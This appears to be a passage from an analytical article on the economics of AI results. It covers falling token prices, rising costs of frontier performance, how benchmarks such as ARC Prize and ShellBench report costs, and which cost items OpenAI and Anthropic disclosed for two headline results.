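After a year, the Navier–Stokes token bill would fall from $6.5 million to $3.9 million at Zhu's rate, or to $500,000 at Roodman and Bye's average rate. Both figures are illustrations, because neither rate comes from open research problems. Epoch AI says the fall might slow because very small models may never make strong agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work. Still, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that today's budget models match the flagships of one quarter earlier on most benchmarks of agents and professional work.

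Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies may be using investors' money to lower prices. Such subsidies probably explain little of the fall in prices up to 2025, since OpenAI's gross margin rose that year. They could explain more of the price cuts on small models in 2026.

The best available performance gets more expensive even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model of the day on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen while token prices fall because the newest models generate far more tokens. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, the better score costs 10 times as much. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending.

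The 3- to 18-fold range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the data end in November 2025. OpenAI's 2026 results fit the pattern loosely. The Navier–Stokes proof cost far more than the ten solutions from a month earlier, but the problem was also much harder.

### How benchmarks report their costs

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, publishes a cost per task next to each system's score. According to Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in late 2024 to run its o3 model at the highest setting. Costs per task are easy to compare between systems, but o3 was not yet on sale, so no customer had paid the price used to calculate this figure.

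Epoch AI publishes the input, output, reasoning and cached token counts from its benchmark runs, so readers can apply whatever prices they like. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied these counts by archived prices to estimate costs. They left out cached tokens on GPQA Diamond, where there were few, but included them on SWE-bench Verified, where they made up a significant part of the cost. They had no historical prices for cached tokens, so they used current ones.

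*ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, explains its cost figures unusually clearly. It gives the date of its list prices, applies a separate rate to cached input, and states that its totals exclude grading, infrastructure and any retries it could not observe. It also names the two models it priced at another model's or another provider's rates, and warns that its estimates "do not establish invoiced cost".

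*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran eight models four times each on coding tasks and found that the most expensive tasks also varied most in cost from run to run. The cost of a single run is therefore least reliable as an estimate for hard problems, which are the ones that make headlines.

A run's length is a poor measure of the chip time it used. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each model three hours per task and reports the time used and an estimated dollar cost. Agents spent 48% to 76% of each run waiting for the model, depending on which model they used, and an outsider can't tell how many other requests the chips were handling during that time.

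### What a result should disclose

Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the price and the resources behind their scores. Six items would let readers work out most of the costs in the earlier sections. The table compares these items with what OpenAI and Anthropic published about their two best-known results.

| Item | What to state | OpenAI, Navier–Stokes | Anthropic, HAWK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
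| Model | Name, version and whether it is on sale | An unnamed internal model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Tokens by type | Fresh input, cached input, visible answer, reasoning | Output only, 130 billion | Not given |
| All attempts | Failed runs, pilot runs and other problems tried | 300 billion output tokens across all problems | The whole HAWK project, but no other targets |
| Price basis | Whose rates, on what date, with which discounts | "Millions of dollars", with no rates | About $100,000 in API cost, with no rates |
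| Hardware hours | Type of chip and total chip-hours | 88 hours of running time, no chip count | About 60 hours of running time, no chip count |
| Human hours | Time spent choosing, guiding and checking | Not given | One researcher over a week |

OpenAI gave tokens without a price, and Anthropic gave a price without tokens, so outsiders can't fully check either bill.

Disclosing chip-hours would help the most, because the speed of OpenAI's chips is the largest unknown in the serving cost of the Navier–Stokes proof. If the chip-hours were known, only the hourly cost would remain uncertain. Companies have a reason to keep chip-hours private, since anyone who also knew the token count could calculate the speed and use it to roughly estimate the size of the model. They could let an auditor see the chip-hours and publish only the resulting cost in dollars.
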